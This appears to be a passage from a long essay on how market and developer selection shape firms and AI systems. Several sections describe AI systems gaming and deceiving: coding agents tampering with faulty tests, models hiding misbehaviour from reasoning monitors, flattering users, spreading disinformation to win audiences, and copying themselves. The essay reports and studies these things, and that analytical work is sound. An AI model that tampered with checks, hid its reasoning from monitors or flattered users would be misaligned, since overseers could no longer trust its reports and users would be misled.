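A firm can also fail because it pays its investors too much. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) models a firm whose earnings vary at random around a positive average. Earnings add to the firm's capital, payments to investors reduce it, and the firm fails if its capital reaches zero. Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected total of these payments, with later payments discounted, because the payments are what investors receive.

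Money kept in the firm insures it against a run of losses, but each extra dollar adds less protection than the one before. Above a certain level, a dollar is worth more paid out to the owners than kept in the firm, so the profit-maximising policy is to pay out everything above that level and nothing below it. Because the firm's capital never rises past that level, a long enough run of losses will ruin it, and such a run is certain to come eventually.

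A firm that pays out a constant amount smaller than its average earnings has no ceiling. Its probability of never failing is

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y / s)

where m is average annual earnings, w is the annual payment to owners, y is starting capital and s is the variance of annual earnings.

Suppose two firms each earn $10 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and investors discount the future at 5% a year. Under the model's formulas, the profit-maximiser's ceiling is about $84 million. If it starts with that amount, it lasts about 120 years on average. If the other firm also starts with $84 million but pays out only $5 million a year, it has an 88% chance of lasting forever.

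The cautious firm's expected payments to investors are worth about $94 million today, compared with $200 million for the profit-maximiser's. That is still more than the $84 million investors put in, so if they require only a 5% return, they will fund the cautious firm as long as it costs less than about $10 million to set up. Dutta and Radner think such a surplus is normal because firms differ in productivity. The return investors can demand depends on the least productive firm they have to fund, so more productive firms can pay that return and have money left for other aims.

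Even if one firm of each type enters every year, almost all the surviving firms are cautious after a very long time. The number of profit-maximisers levels off at about 120, because failures eventually match arrivals, while the number of cautious firms keeps rising by about 0.88 a year.

The main weakness of the result as a guide to real economies is how long it takes to emerge. In this example, profit-maximisers would still make up around four in ten of the surviving firms after a century, and about one in eight after a thousand years. Few industries stay the same for anything like that long. More volatile earnings would speed up the decline.

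Another weakness is that the model counts firms without weighting them by size. Dutta and Radner mention a related model, by Dutta and Sundaram, in which firms that aim to survive come to outnumber profit-maximisers, but the few remaining profit-maximisers hold most of the wealth. Dutta and Radner also acknowledge that outsiders might take over a firm that hoards cash if the takeover were cheap enough.

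The survivors in Dutta and Radner's model are still good at making money. If profit meant earnings, as it does in Nelson and Winter's work, rather than payments to owners, fully rational profit-maximisers would win. But the model casts doubt on whether competition makes managers pay those earnings to owners. An AI manager that ran a business well but kept the earnings for its own purposes could outlast one loyal to shareholders.

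### What firm data show

Economists can rarely observe a firm's aims, so in most studies of selection they test whether more productive firms survive and grow. Productivity is also hard to observe, and researchers usually estimate it by dividing a firm's revenue by its inputs, which mixes how much the firm produces with how much it charges. A factory that produces 10% more than average from the same inputs but charges about 10% less looks average by this measure.

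Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, avoided this problem by studying 11 simple products, including concrete, sugar and cardboard boxes, for which the US manufacturing census recorded physical quantities. They had nearly 18,000 observations of factories between 1977 and 1997. More efficient factories were less likely to close, but so were factories that faced stronger demand, and demand mattered several times as much. Markets were selecting for profitability, as Alchian had expected, but physical efficiency was a fairly small part of profitability, so an inefficient factory with loyal customers could do very well.

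Firms' growth is only loosely related to their productivity. *Productivity, Market Selection, and Corporate Growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) compared manufacturing firms in France, Germany, the UK and the US. Productivity accounted for at most about a fifth of the differences in how fast firms grew. Most of that came from changes in a firm's own productivity, and being more productive than its competitors made little difference. This weakens the theory, because selection between firms depends on more productive firms growing faster than their competitors. A type of firm that starts with 1% of a market would need about 94 years to reach half of it if it grew 5% a year faster than its rivals, but about 460 years if it grew only 1% faster.

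Selection can temporarily favour less efficient firms. *Economic Darwinism During Recessions* (2007) describes a study by Nishimura, Nakajima and Kiyota of Japanese firms from 1994 to 1998, which found that efficient firms closed while inefficient ones survived during the banking crisis of 1996 and 1997. Luck can have a similar effect without a crisis. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* reviews a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which a firm's performance is the sum of its skill and its luck. If luck tends to persist from year to year and is occasionally extreme, the most successful firms are increasingly the lucky ones, and selection can work against the most skilled. The same review covers Barnett's finding that large firms are sheltered from competition, so those that survive can be weaker competitors than small survivors.

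Companies owned by foundations offer more direct evidence of whether firms with aims other than profit survive. Danish foundations control several large businesses, including Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk. A foundation has no owners who can claim the profits, and its purpose under its charter may be to preserve the company or support science. According to a widely quoted figure from research by Steen Thomsen and colleagues, about 60% of Danish foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, compared with about 10% of other companies.

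Dutta and Radner's model would predict that gap, since foundations can afford to leave money in the business. But the gap probably overstates the effect of ownership, because founders tend to leave a company to a foundation once it has succeeded, and such companies were more likely to last anyway. A company can also last a century without growing faster than its competitors. The Danish record is therefore good evidence that firms with aims other than profit can survive in the market, but weaker evidence that competition makes those aims more common.

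### Firms that adopt AI

Large firms were the first to benefit from AI. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, measured adoption by the share of US job advertisements that list AI skills, which rose from about 0.5% in 2010 to more than 2.5% in 2025. Sales tended to grow more at firms where this share rose more.

At the industry level, each additional standard deviation of growth in AI share between 2010 and 2018 was associated with a rise of about eight percentage points in the largest firm's share of sales. Between 2019 and 2025, the rise was 0.1 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Markups, the gap between prices and costs, rose with AI use in both periods, by about 5% in the first and 4% in the second. The estimates use the sales of listed companies and cover 88 industries in the earlier period and 86 in the later one.

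Firooz and colleagues explain the change with a model in which adopting AI has a fixed cost. At first only large firms can afford it, and cheaper AI helps them take market share from smaller firms. Later, smaller firms adopt it too and win some of that share back. In the model, concentration peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. About 18% of US firms already do, so the model predicts that concentration will fall as AI spreads further. It also predicts that markups will keep rising if AI spreads because it becomes cheaper or better, but will eventually fall if it spreads because adopting it gets easier.

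These are correlations, and job advertisements are an increasingly poor measure of adoption. A company that rents AI agents and hires nobody wouldn't appear as an adopter. The estimates also don't show which firms closed, so they are better evidence about growth than about survival.

The gains may take time. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran and colleagues found that productivity at US manufacturers tended to fall soon after they adopted AI, although early adopters later grew faster than other firms. If selection acts quickly, it could drive adopters out of business during the dip. Large firms can more easily survive it, which might be another reason for their early lead.

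### When every firm delegates strategy to AI

Firms might also let AI choose what business they are in. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a paper in *Strategy Science*, models an industry in which every firm lets an AI agent choose its business model. Each agent has a catalogue that may contain billions of business models. It forecasts the results of each, picks one, and revises its forecasts after seeing what happens. Each agent tries to maximise its firm's market value, so misalignment plays no part.

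The agents come to predict the future almost perfectly, but only for the business models they use. Suppose an agent believes that selling software outright would earn 8 and selling subscriptions 5. It sells outright and earns 8. If subscriptions would have earned 12, the agent doesn't find out, because it never sells them. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. Each agent's choice is best given its beliefs, and the evidence it collects never contradicts those beliefs.

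Profits can stay high in this state because firms may settle into different niches and have no reason to imitate each other. New business models become rare long before the agents have tried everything in their catalogues. A human manager could restart the search by adding a new idea to the catalogue, but has less reason to intervene the better the AI performs.

The danger for selection is a loss of variety. Growth can reward subscriptions only if some firm tries them, and a market of competent profit-maximisers may never do so, though a newcomer with odd beliefs or unusual aims might. Friedman's argument assumes that some firm in the market already behaves in the best way. In this model there may be no such firm, even though every firm is trying to maximise its value.

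### What would change the strength of selection

AI would strengthen selection between firms most directly by making good firms easier to copy. In Dutta and Radner's model, the traditional argument that competition favours profit-maximisers holds if the most productive firm can be copied instantly and without limit, because investors would then never need to fund any other kind of firm. If copying takes any time, firms that don't maximise profit can survive. Software could make copying much faster, though more so for a firm's owner than for its rivals.

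Faster growth by successful firms would also help competition favour profit-seeking. If AI let these firms expand without first hiring and training people, they could turn profits into market share sooner. The weak link that Dosi and colleagues found between productivity and growth might then strengthen, but only if AI also reduced the role of luck. When ten firms each bet on a different use of a new technology, the winner may just have guessed right.

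Selection would weaken if every company in an industry rented the same model and gave it similar instructions, because the AI would then have the same aims in the firms that grew as in the firms that shrank.

High markups also weaken the pressure to seek profit, because they let a firm survive its mistakes. A company with a 20% profit margin can spend 10% of its revenue on something its owners don't want and still make money, while a company with a 5% margin can't. If markups continue to rise with AI use, misaligned managers will be able to spend more on things the owners don't want.

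In the model in *How Darwinian Should an Economy Be?*, harsher selection helps an economy keep up with shocks, but it also removes firms that do badly now and would do well under later conditions. After the next change, the economy has few firms suited to the new conditions and takes longer to produce more of them. AI might well make such changes more frequent. That would strengthen Winter's objection, because a rule's profitability one year would be a poorer guide to its profitability the next.

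Stronger selection wouldn't necessarily mean more profit-seeking. In a market with many small firms, it would favour profit-seeking, roughly as Friedman expected. With two or three large firms, it could instead favour those that hurt their rivals, and would do so faster than weaker selection. The decline in concentration that Firooz and colleagues predict would therefore affect which aims spread among firms, as well as how much customers pay.

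## Who decides which AI systems are copied

A firm can only grow with AI systems that a developer has trained, tested and agreed to sell. Developers reject many versions of each system before any firm can buy it, so their choices limit which motivations the systems on the market can have.

### From training to retirement

In training, an AI system attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The same network is adjusted throughout, so the competition at this stage is between tendencies inside it. Whole models start to compete when the developer compares finished versions.

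| Stage | What competes | Who chooses | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Tendencies inside one network | Automatic graders and human raters | Scores on single tasks |
| Choice among versions | Models | The developer's researchers | Benchmarks and safety tests |
| Release | Models | The developer's managers, within the law | Test results and rivals' products |
| Deployment | Models and the agents built on them | Firms and their customers | Results at work |
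| Retirement | Models | The developer, or everyone who has a copy | Running costs and demand |

Software already makes some of the early choices about which AI systems are copied. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system, picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the result on software bugs and coding exercises. An agent's score largely determines whether it is picked for further rewriting. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry points out that people still chose the tests.

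Later stages of selection can reverse the effect of earlier ones. Suppose a developer starts with equal numbers of honest and flattering versions of an assistant, and its safety tests pass 90% of the honest versions and 30% of the flattering ones. Honest versions then outnumber flattering ones three to one at release. If each flattering version attracts four times as many users as each honest one, the flattering versions will have 57% of the users.

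### Which motivations survive

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a "behavioral selection model" for predicting the motivations of AI systems. Under this model, motivations survive if they cause the behaviour that gets a system selected, whether or not anyone wanted those motivations. The developer's wishes matter only if they affect which behaviour gets selected.

Suppose a developer trains a coding agent on tasks with automatic tests, and in five tasks out of 100 the test is faulty and rejects correct work. An agent motivated to do what the developer intended passes 95. An agent motivated to pass tests does honest work on the same 95, tampers with the other five tests and passes all 100, so it scores about 5% higher (100/95) in each round. If training worked like the simple selection equation, a test-passing motivation that began with 1% of the influence over the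 agent's behaviour would have half of it after about 90 rounds. Training doesn't follow that equation exactly, but a training run can include thousands of updates.

Penalties can deter tampering if the developer catches it often enough. If an agent gains one point for a pass and loses two when the developer catches it tampering, tampering gains points on average only if fewer than a third of the attempts are caught. But the agent can also learn to tamper only where nobody is looking. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models continued to misbehave but hid it.

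When several motivations lead to the same high-scoring behaviour, their relative influence after training depends on how easily training produces each one. A later stage of selection can still favour some of them over others. Habits that suit short test tasks may fail in a job that lasts for months, whereas a power-seeking system has a reason to please whoever is choosing at each stage.

### Competition and selfishness

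In his 2023 paper applying Lewontin's conditions to AI agents, Hendrycks argued that competition would favour selfish agents. Companies and armed forces would hand more decisions to AI to keep up with their rivals, and would drop human checks that seemed to slow them down. An agent whose only rule is to avoid being caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it, so it does better whenever it could gain from an undetected crime. An agent built into its owner's daily operations is also harder to switch off than a standalone one, so it lasts longer. AI generations could be very short, so these differences could add up quickly.

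Hendrycks calls a system selfish if it spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. An AI that takes over someone's job can count. This broad definition makes the prediction easier to defend, but also less alarming than the word "selfish" suggests, because many of the systems it covers would be doing what their owners bought them to do.

### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied that selection produces whatever the selector rewards. They agree that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but think those conditions are too weak to predict selfishness. To draw finer distinctions, they use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian spaces", which place an evolving population along several dimensions. These include how faithfully traits are copied, whether small changes in a trait have small effects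 on fitness, and how much success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck.

AI development differs greatly from the textbook case of evolution in several ways. Developers borrow ideas from each other, which mixes the lines of descent, and they often make large planned changes instead of many small random ones. Boudry and Friederich put the most weight on how far intelligent agents direct the process. The more selection is done by people who can foresee its results, the less reason there is to expect AI systems to develop the selfishness common in wild animals.

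AI systems whose copying is controlled by people can be compared to domestic animals. A population is domesticated when people control its reproduction, which is why some biologists consider house cats only partly domesticated. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, and many breeds became obedient. Other breeders bred dogs to fight. An army could likewise breed AI systems to kill, and they would still be domesticated in this sense, so the term doesn't imply safety.

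Boudry and Friederich call an AI selfish if its own continued existence is one of its unconditional goals, regardless of what its designers want. They accuse Hendrycks of changing definitions, because he uses Lewontin's broad conditions to show that AI systems evolve, then predicts traits that only blind selection tends to produce.

They also deny that fierce competition makes a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers and regulators punish accidents. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the costs contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. The comparison with aviation is weakest if misalignment never causes a catastrophe, because buyers and regulators then get no signal as obvious as a plane crash. A firm could lose money to a slightly misaligned system for years without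 learning why.

A clever AI might also fool its developers by hiding its selfishness until after release. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. A Darwinian explanation would need deception to build up over many generations without developers ever selecting against it effectively. Their reply works against an account in which deception is the only cause of selfishness, but not against the behavioral selection model, in which the coding agent starts to deceive because deception scores well, with no prior wish to survive.

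### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels joined the dispute with *Evolvable AI*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish a breeder setting, in which people set the criteria and control which systems reproduce, from an ecosystem setting, in which selection arises from open competition that nobody controls.

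Researchers have deliberately created small ecosystems of programs. In Tierra, programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and nobody chose which ones were copied. Parasitic programs appeared, followed by others that lived off the parasites. Tierra ran inside a closed system, but Müller and colleagues think AI development is moving towards conditions in which something similar could happen outside one.

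Their main objection to the comparison with domestication, which Boudry quotes at length, is that farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or fur that had little to do with whether people could control them. Developers select AI systems for intelligence, the trait that let people control animals. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed the best players without becoming harder to control. Chess programs do show that skill doesn't automatically bring a wish for power, but they only choose moves, while a system that runs a purchasing department can act in many more ways.

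Müller and colleagues also doubt that anyone controls the breeding of AI systems. Hobbyists, users and competitors all copy and modify them, and even if the developer selects for docility, a platform may later select systems that hold attention or evade filters. Boudry replies that dogs and crops also had thousands of independent breeders. Having many breeders with different tastes might even make one selfish type less likely to take over, much as dog breeders produced very different dogs.

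That answer works best if each breeder wants something different. Thousands of firms that all copy whichever agent reports the best quarterly results would push in the same direction, and they might not know what they were favouring. Darwin called it unconscious selection when people changed a breed simply by keeping the animals they liked best. Similarly, a sales manager who keeps the agents that close the most deals is selecting among them, but without foreseeing how the choice will affect honesty.

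Boudry condensed these arguments into a commentary for the journal in July. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that people increasingly have to judge complex AI systems by outward behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. If a system fails badly once in 100,000 tasks, a developer that runs 10,000 test tasks has less than a 10% chance of seeing the failure, while customers who give the system ten million tasks a day would see it about 100 times a day.

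Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. But they did have accidents, and Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato plants that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

Boudry also responds that today's language models don't deceive in the biological sense. On this view, a moth with misleading wing patterns survives because the patterns work, whereas a deployed model's future doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. This seems too strong, because training in Baker and colleagues' experiment strengthened whatever got past the monitor, so successful concealment affected which tendencies survived. A firm that copies the agents with the best-looking reports also makes an agent's future after release depend on how well it deceives.

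Both sides agree that AI systems copying themselves in the wild would be dangerous. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or by exploiting security flaws in other computers. The experiments show that AI systems can copy themselves, but in an ecosystem setting the copies would also need to vary, find computing power and keep running while people tried to delete them. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to measure whether an AI system and the software around it can evolve, because the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is otherwise hard to apply.

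Boudry thinks that some AI systems will probably escape human control eventually, and that trying to destroy them would favour the ones hardest to destroy, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. But he expects a long contest with no final winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Escaped systems would also descend from domesticated ones. A reader of Boudry's essay compared them to feral dogs, which still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them.

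### Where the sides disagree

An assistant that people use more than is good for them shows how far the argument depends on definitions.

| | What makes an AI selfish | Is the overused assistant selfish? |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | It spreads at the expense of others | Yes, if its spread harms people |
| Boudry and Friederich | Its own existence is an unconditional goal | No, if it only does what its sellers want |
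| Müller and colleagues | Going by their examples, it has traits that help it spread despite its developer's efforts | Yes, if the developer tried to prevent overuse |

Everyone in the dispute could accept that a market might spread an engagement-seeking assistant. Boudry compares such AI to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive, and blames the harm on the companies' wish for profit. Müller and colleagues ask who was really in control when people bred cannabis plants to be more potent. The two accounts describe the same process and don't imply different forecasts of what will sell.

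The remaining disagreement is a factual one about the selectors. Boudry and Friederich expect people to notice undesirable traits and stop copying the systems that have them. Hendrycks expects competition to make people ignore these traits, and Müller and colleagues expect people to miss them or to lose control of copying. If misalignment causes no catastrophe, the most important of these questions is whether people notice, because an unnoticed trait can spread through ordinary purchases even while people control every copy.

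Ramsey and Tao (2026) hold that selfishness isn't the main danger. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich and argues that selection for usefulness produces sycophants, systems that slavishly please their users. Such a system wouldn't try to dominate anyone, but it might confirm a user's unrealistic beliefs until they became more extreme. Sycophancy is a form of misalignment that helps an AI sell, so breeders have less reason to remove it than to remove open disobedience.

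### How much control breeders have now

Because most models descend from a few foundation models, a handful of developers choose which designs are copied into the systems that a very large number of firms use. *We're not on track to explore the whole design space* (2026) argues that the cost of computing power and the habit of building on earlier models will confine developers to a tiny fraction of the possible designs. That supports the domestication view in one respect, since ruthless designs that nobody builds can't spread. But a flaw shared by the few foundation models would reach nearly every firm. Firms can still vary their agents, mostly through how they instruct and equip them.

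Developers have less control over copying. Those who release open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run, copy and alter the model. According to a calculation in Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the best of these models trailed the best closed ones by about three months. A developer that keeps a capability to itself can therefore expect rivals to offer something similar for download fairly soon. Once thousands of people have saved an open-weight model, nobody can withdraw it the way a developer can switch off a closed one.

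The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, one of the institutes behind the April paper, reports that the researchers believe people must keep absolute and complete central control over AI reproduction. Such control is already impossible for models whose weights developers have published. Open weights alone don't create an ecosystem setting. For now, these models are in a breeder setting with a great many breeders, because a person still has to decide to run each copy and pay for the hardware.

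The Chinese developer Moonshot recently weakened a skill that some users would value. It removed cyberattack material from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The change can't have hurt the model's overall performance much, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best downloadable model in Raschka's comparison.

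The case is good evidence that competing developers sometimes select for safety, but weaker evidence that such selection lasts. Even the reduced score was far above the previous model's 33%. Moonshot also published the weights in November, so anyone with the missing material and enough computing power can try to train the skill back in.

### Breeders who compete

Foresight protects against harmful traits only while the people who exercise it stay in business. A developer that tests its models for longer releases them later, and a firm that audits its agents pays for the audits. If the delay and expense slow growth, careful developers and firms become rarer, even if all those that remain choose their systems intelligently and deliberately. Competition can also reward care. Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong reasons to build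 better alignment tools, and that newer models score better on alignment tests. The scores are encouraging, but they would also rise if models were only getting better at taking the tests.

Lo and Zhao treat those who decide which AI systems are copied as a population that is itself under selection. In their model, an aligned AI uses some of its resources to help people, while a self-directed one uses everything to copy itself. Helping people in general doesn't make an AI lineage spread, because its competitors share the benefits. Helping gives a lineage an advantage only if people give something back to the lineages that helped.

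People can decide which AI systems are copied when they restore them after a breakdown. Copies of one model share weights and infrastructure, so a single fault can disable them all. Suppose the number of aligned copies grows by 5% in a normal year and the number of self-directed copies by 10%, but a fault disables every copy in one year out of ten. If people restore 80% of the aligned copies and 40% of the self-directed ones, the aligned copies increase by about 2% a year in the long run and the self-directed copies decrease by about 0.6%. If people can't tell them apart and restore 60% of each, the aligned copies decrease by about 0.7% a year and the self-directed copies increase by about 3.5%. Lo and Zhao find that selection can favour a lineage that mixes the two behaviours, but that it favours one with no aligned behaviour if people's choices are too inaccurate or the AI systems can largely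 restore themselves.

Telling the systems apart takes effort, and everyone benefits from the result. Suppose ten firms use agents from the same supplier, and each can spend $1 million a year on checking how the agents behave. Each firm's checks improve the agents, which is worth $0.3 million to each of the ten firms. If all ten check, each gains $3 million and spends $1 million, so it nets $2 million. If one firm stops checking, it still gains $2.7 million and spends nothing, while the other nine net $1.7 million each. If every firm stops, none of them gains anything.

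A private benefit from checking, such as fewer errors in the firm's own accounts, would have to be fairly large to prevent this. If it were worth $0.8 million, a firm maximizing its profit would keep checking, because stopping saves only $0.7 million. But the firm would net $2.5 million while a rival that didn't check netted $2.7 million, so the rival would grow faster. Lo and Zhao find that when checking brings some private benefit, it survives only if enough people already do it. When fewer people check, the AI systems become less aligned, which makes checking less worthwhile for those who still do it.

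AI systems can also become too numerous for the people overseeing them. In Lo and Zhao's model, as the AI population grows, a limited supply of human help is divided among more systems, which weakens the reward for alignment even if the technology stays the same. According to Durham University's *New paper identifies significant new threat posed by AI proliferation*, Brendan Kelters draws a related conclusion from work on how social norms evolve: AI systems will tend to behave less kindly as they gain influence over the environment they share with people.

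Harsher control isn't a reliable substitute for accurate checking. Lo and Zhao find that penalties produce real compliance only within a certain range of severity. Weak penalties leave self-directed behaviour profitable, and very strong ones can make it more profitable to look aligned or evade control. When restrictions work, the alignment they produce fades after people lift them, unless aligned systems keep getting more support than others.

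## What buyers of AI reward

AI systems depend heavily on paying customers to stay in use, and those customers' choices shape how AI develops. A product that sells earns its developer the money to run more of it and build its successor, so its traits spread by selection. Developers also redesign their products by studying ratings, usage figures and cancellations, then training the next version towards whatever customers seem to like. A single update can change the AI that millions of people use.

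Customers and regulators may shape AI values more than the developers' own moral views do. A company that doesn't give customers what they want usually loses them to one that does, and every company has to obey the law. The argument is weaker if training AI is so expensive that only a few developers remain, because unhappy customers then have few alternatives. A very rich developer may also have some influence over the law.

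### What buyers can check

A firm that buys a coding agent can run the code. If the code keeps failing, the firm cancels, so bad coding agents lose their customers even if nobody understands what is wrong with them. Advice is harder to check. Someone who asks an AI about a business plan and gets praise may not learn for years that the plan was bad, and may give the praise a high rating in the meantime.

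Buyers' incentives also depend on who is harmed. A shop can measure exactly how much its AI sales agent sells. If the agent sells more by making up product features, the harm falls on the shop's customers, and the shop has a reason to keep the agent even if it knows what the agent is doing. Better information would protect the person with the business plan, but it wouldn't change the shop's incentives.

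Even buyers who can check a trait perfectly may not reward it consistently. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026) simulated ten users who chose among AI systems to answer factual questions and changed their preferences based only on whether the answers were right. The most accurate system, Qwen3, ended with 58% of the questions in a market where it had been present from the start, but 36% in one it entered halfway through. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3.2 were almost as accurate, yet they ended with 5% and 12% in the first of those markets. With only ten users, much of this variation is probably luck, but early luck can last because users return to whatever has worked for them.

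### Winning over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what AI models learn from an audience that can't check what the models say. They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to appeal to simulated customers, voters and social media users.

In the sales setting, a model read an electronics product's Amazon description and wrote two pitches for the product. Twenty simulated customers with different life stories, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, commented on the pitches and chose one. In the elections setting, the model wrote campaign statements from real candidates' biographies, and in the social media setting it wrote posts about news articles. The model had instructions to stay truthful.

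El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning behind it, and discards the other message. Text feedback also trains the model to predict the audience's comments, which may teach it what people liked about a message. Each trained model then competed against its original version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles, and GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content. The table gives some of the results for text feedback.

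| Setting and model | Contests won after training | Behaviour | Messages with it before | Messages with it after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
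| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Both models' campaign statements also contained more populist rhetoric, and their posts encouraged unsafe behaviour more often. Rejection fine-tuning gave slightly smaller gains on average and had similar effects on harmful behaviour. Some of the falsehoods were small. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material, and one post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

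The paper's abstract sounds more dramatic because it gives relative increases. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first number comes from rejection fine-tuning and the second from text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, Llama's deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. The election figures combine results from the two models in a similar way. The "increase in sales" means that simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitch in 56.3% of comparisons, not that anyone bought anything.

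Deception also probably did not cause most of the gain in sales. After training, Llama misrepresented the product in 26 of every 1,000 pitches. Even if all of those pitches won only because of their false claims, they would account for just 2.6 points of the 5.9-point gain in win rate, though deception could account for more if the checker missed many false claims. Qwen misrepresented the product over 50% more often after rejection fine-tuning, but its win rate hardly changed. In Sober's terms, there may have been selection of deception without much selection for it. One could test this by removing the false claims from winning pitches and checking whether the pitches still win.

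The results also depend on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people with facts such as age and income instead of life stories, training still made the messages more successful and increased misrepresentation and populism by almost a fifth on average. But disinformation in the election statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. This supports the finding that the training makes pitches more persuasive, but it doesn't show that false claims would remain profitable in a real shop, where a customer can return the watch case and leave a bad review. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise fabrications because they know things that a simulated audience doesn't.

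### The sycophantic update

OpenAI ran into a similar problem with real users in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

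User approval influenced the launch as well as the training. In a small trial, users seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. In its first statement, quoted on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users rate an answer within seconds, usually before finding out whether it was any good, so they can reward flattery and later regret it.

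When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In January 2026, when only 0.1% of users chose the model each day, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire it in February. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that that 0.1% could be about 100,000 people. Some of them were trying to use the original to train their own copies.

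The 0.1% figure probably understates demand, because it counts users who couldn't choose GPT-4o. But the users who missed GPT-4o said they missed its warmth, which isn't the same as sycophancy, and OpenAI had withdrawn the April update months earlier.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o, but the model's warmth carried over to its successors. OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's supporters, a small group of devoted customers, directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Model release notes*, the company made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by default a week before it announced GPT-4o's retirement.

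OpenAI also said in January that users had complained of unnecessary refusals and preachy answers, and promised to address both. Many of those complaints are surely fair, but some refusals protect people other than the user, who can't rate the answer.

The economist Tyler Cowen considers the selection pressures on AI fairly benign. In *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*, a March 2026 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he compares buyers of AI with people choosing mates. Some women may prefer men who sleep around, even though such men are bad for them. This preference can survive because their sons may do the same, which spreads the mothers' genes. A consumer who picks a bad AI model gets no such benefit. Cowen therefore expects consumers to reward usefulness and, unfortunately, sycophancy, but not to develop anything like the preference for bad mates.

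Users' attachment to GPT-4o suggests one way the contrast could be too sharp. A product can change what its users want, so a preference for a certain kind of AI can spread along with the AI that creates it. This link could be even closer if AI agents did the buying, because the same model might then supply both the product and the preference for it.

### Several misaligned providers

Buyers who can't find an aligned AI might still do well if several misaligned ones compete for influence over them. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, imagine a doctor who consults AI systems built by drug companies. Each system favours treatments that work, but also favours its own company's drug. In this made-up example, the numbers show how good each treatment is for the patient and how much each AI favours it:

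| Treatment | Value to the patient | Company A's AI | Company B's AI | Average of the two AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Drug B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Exercise | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

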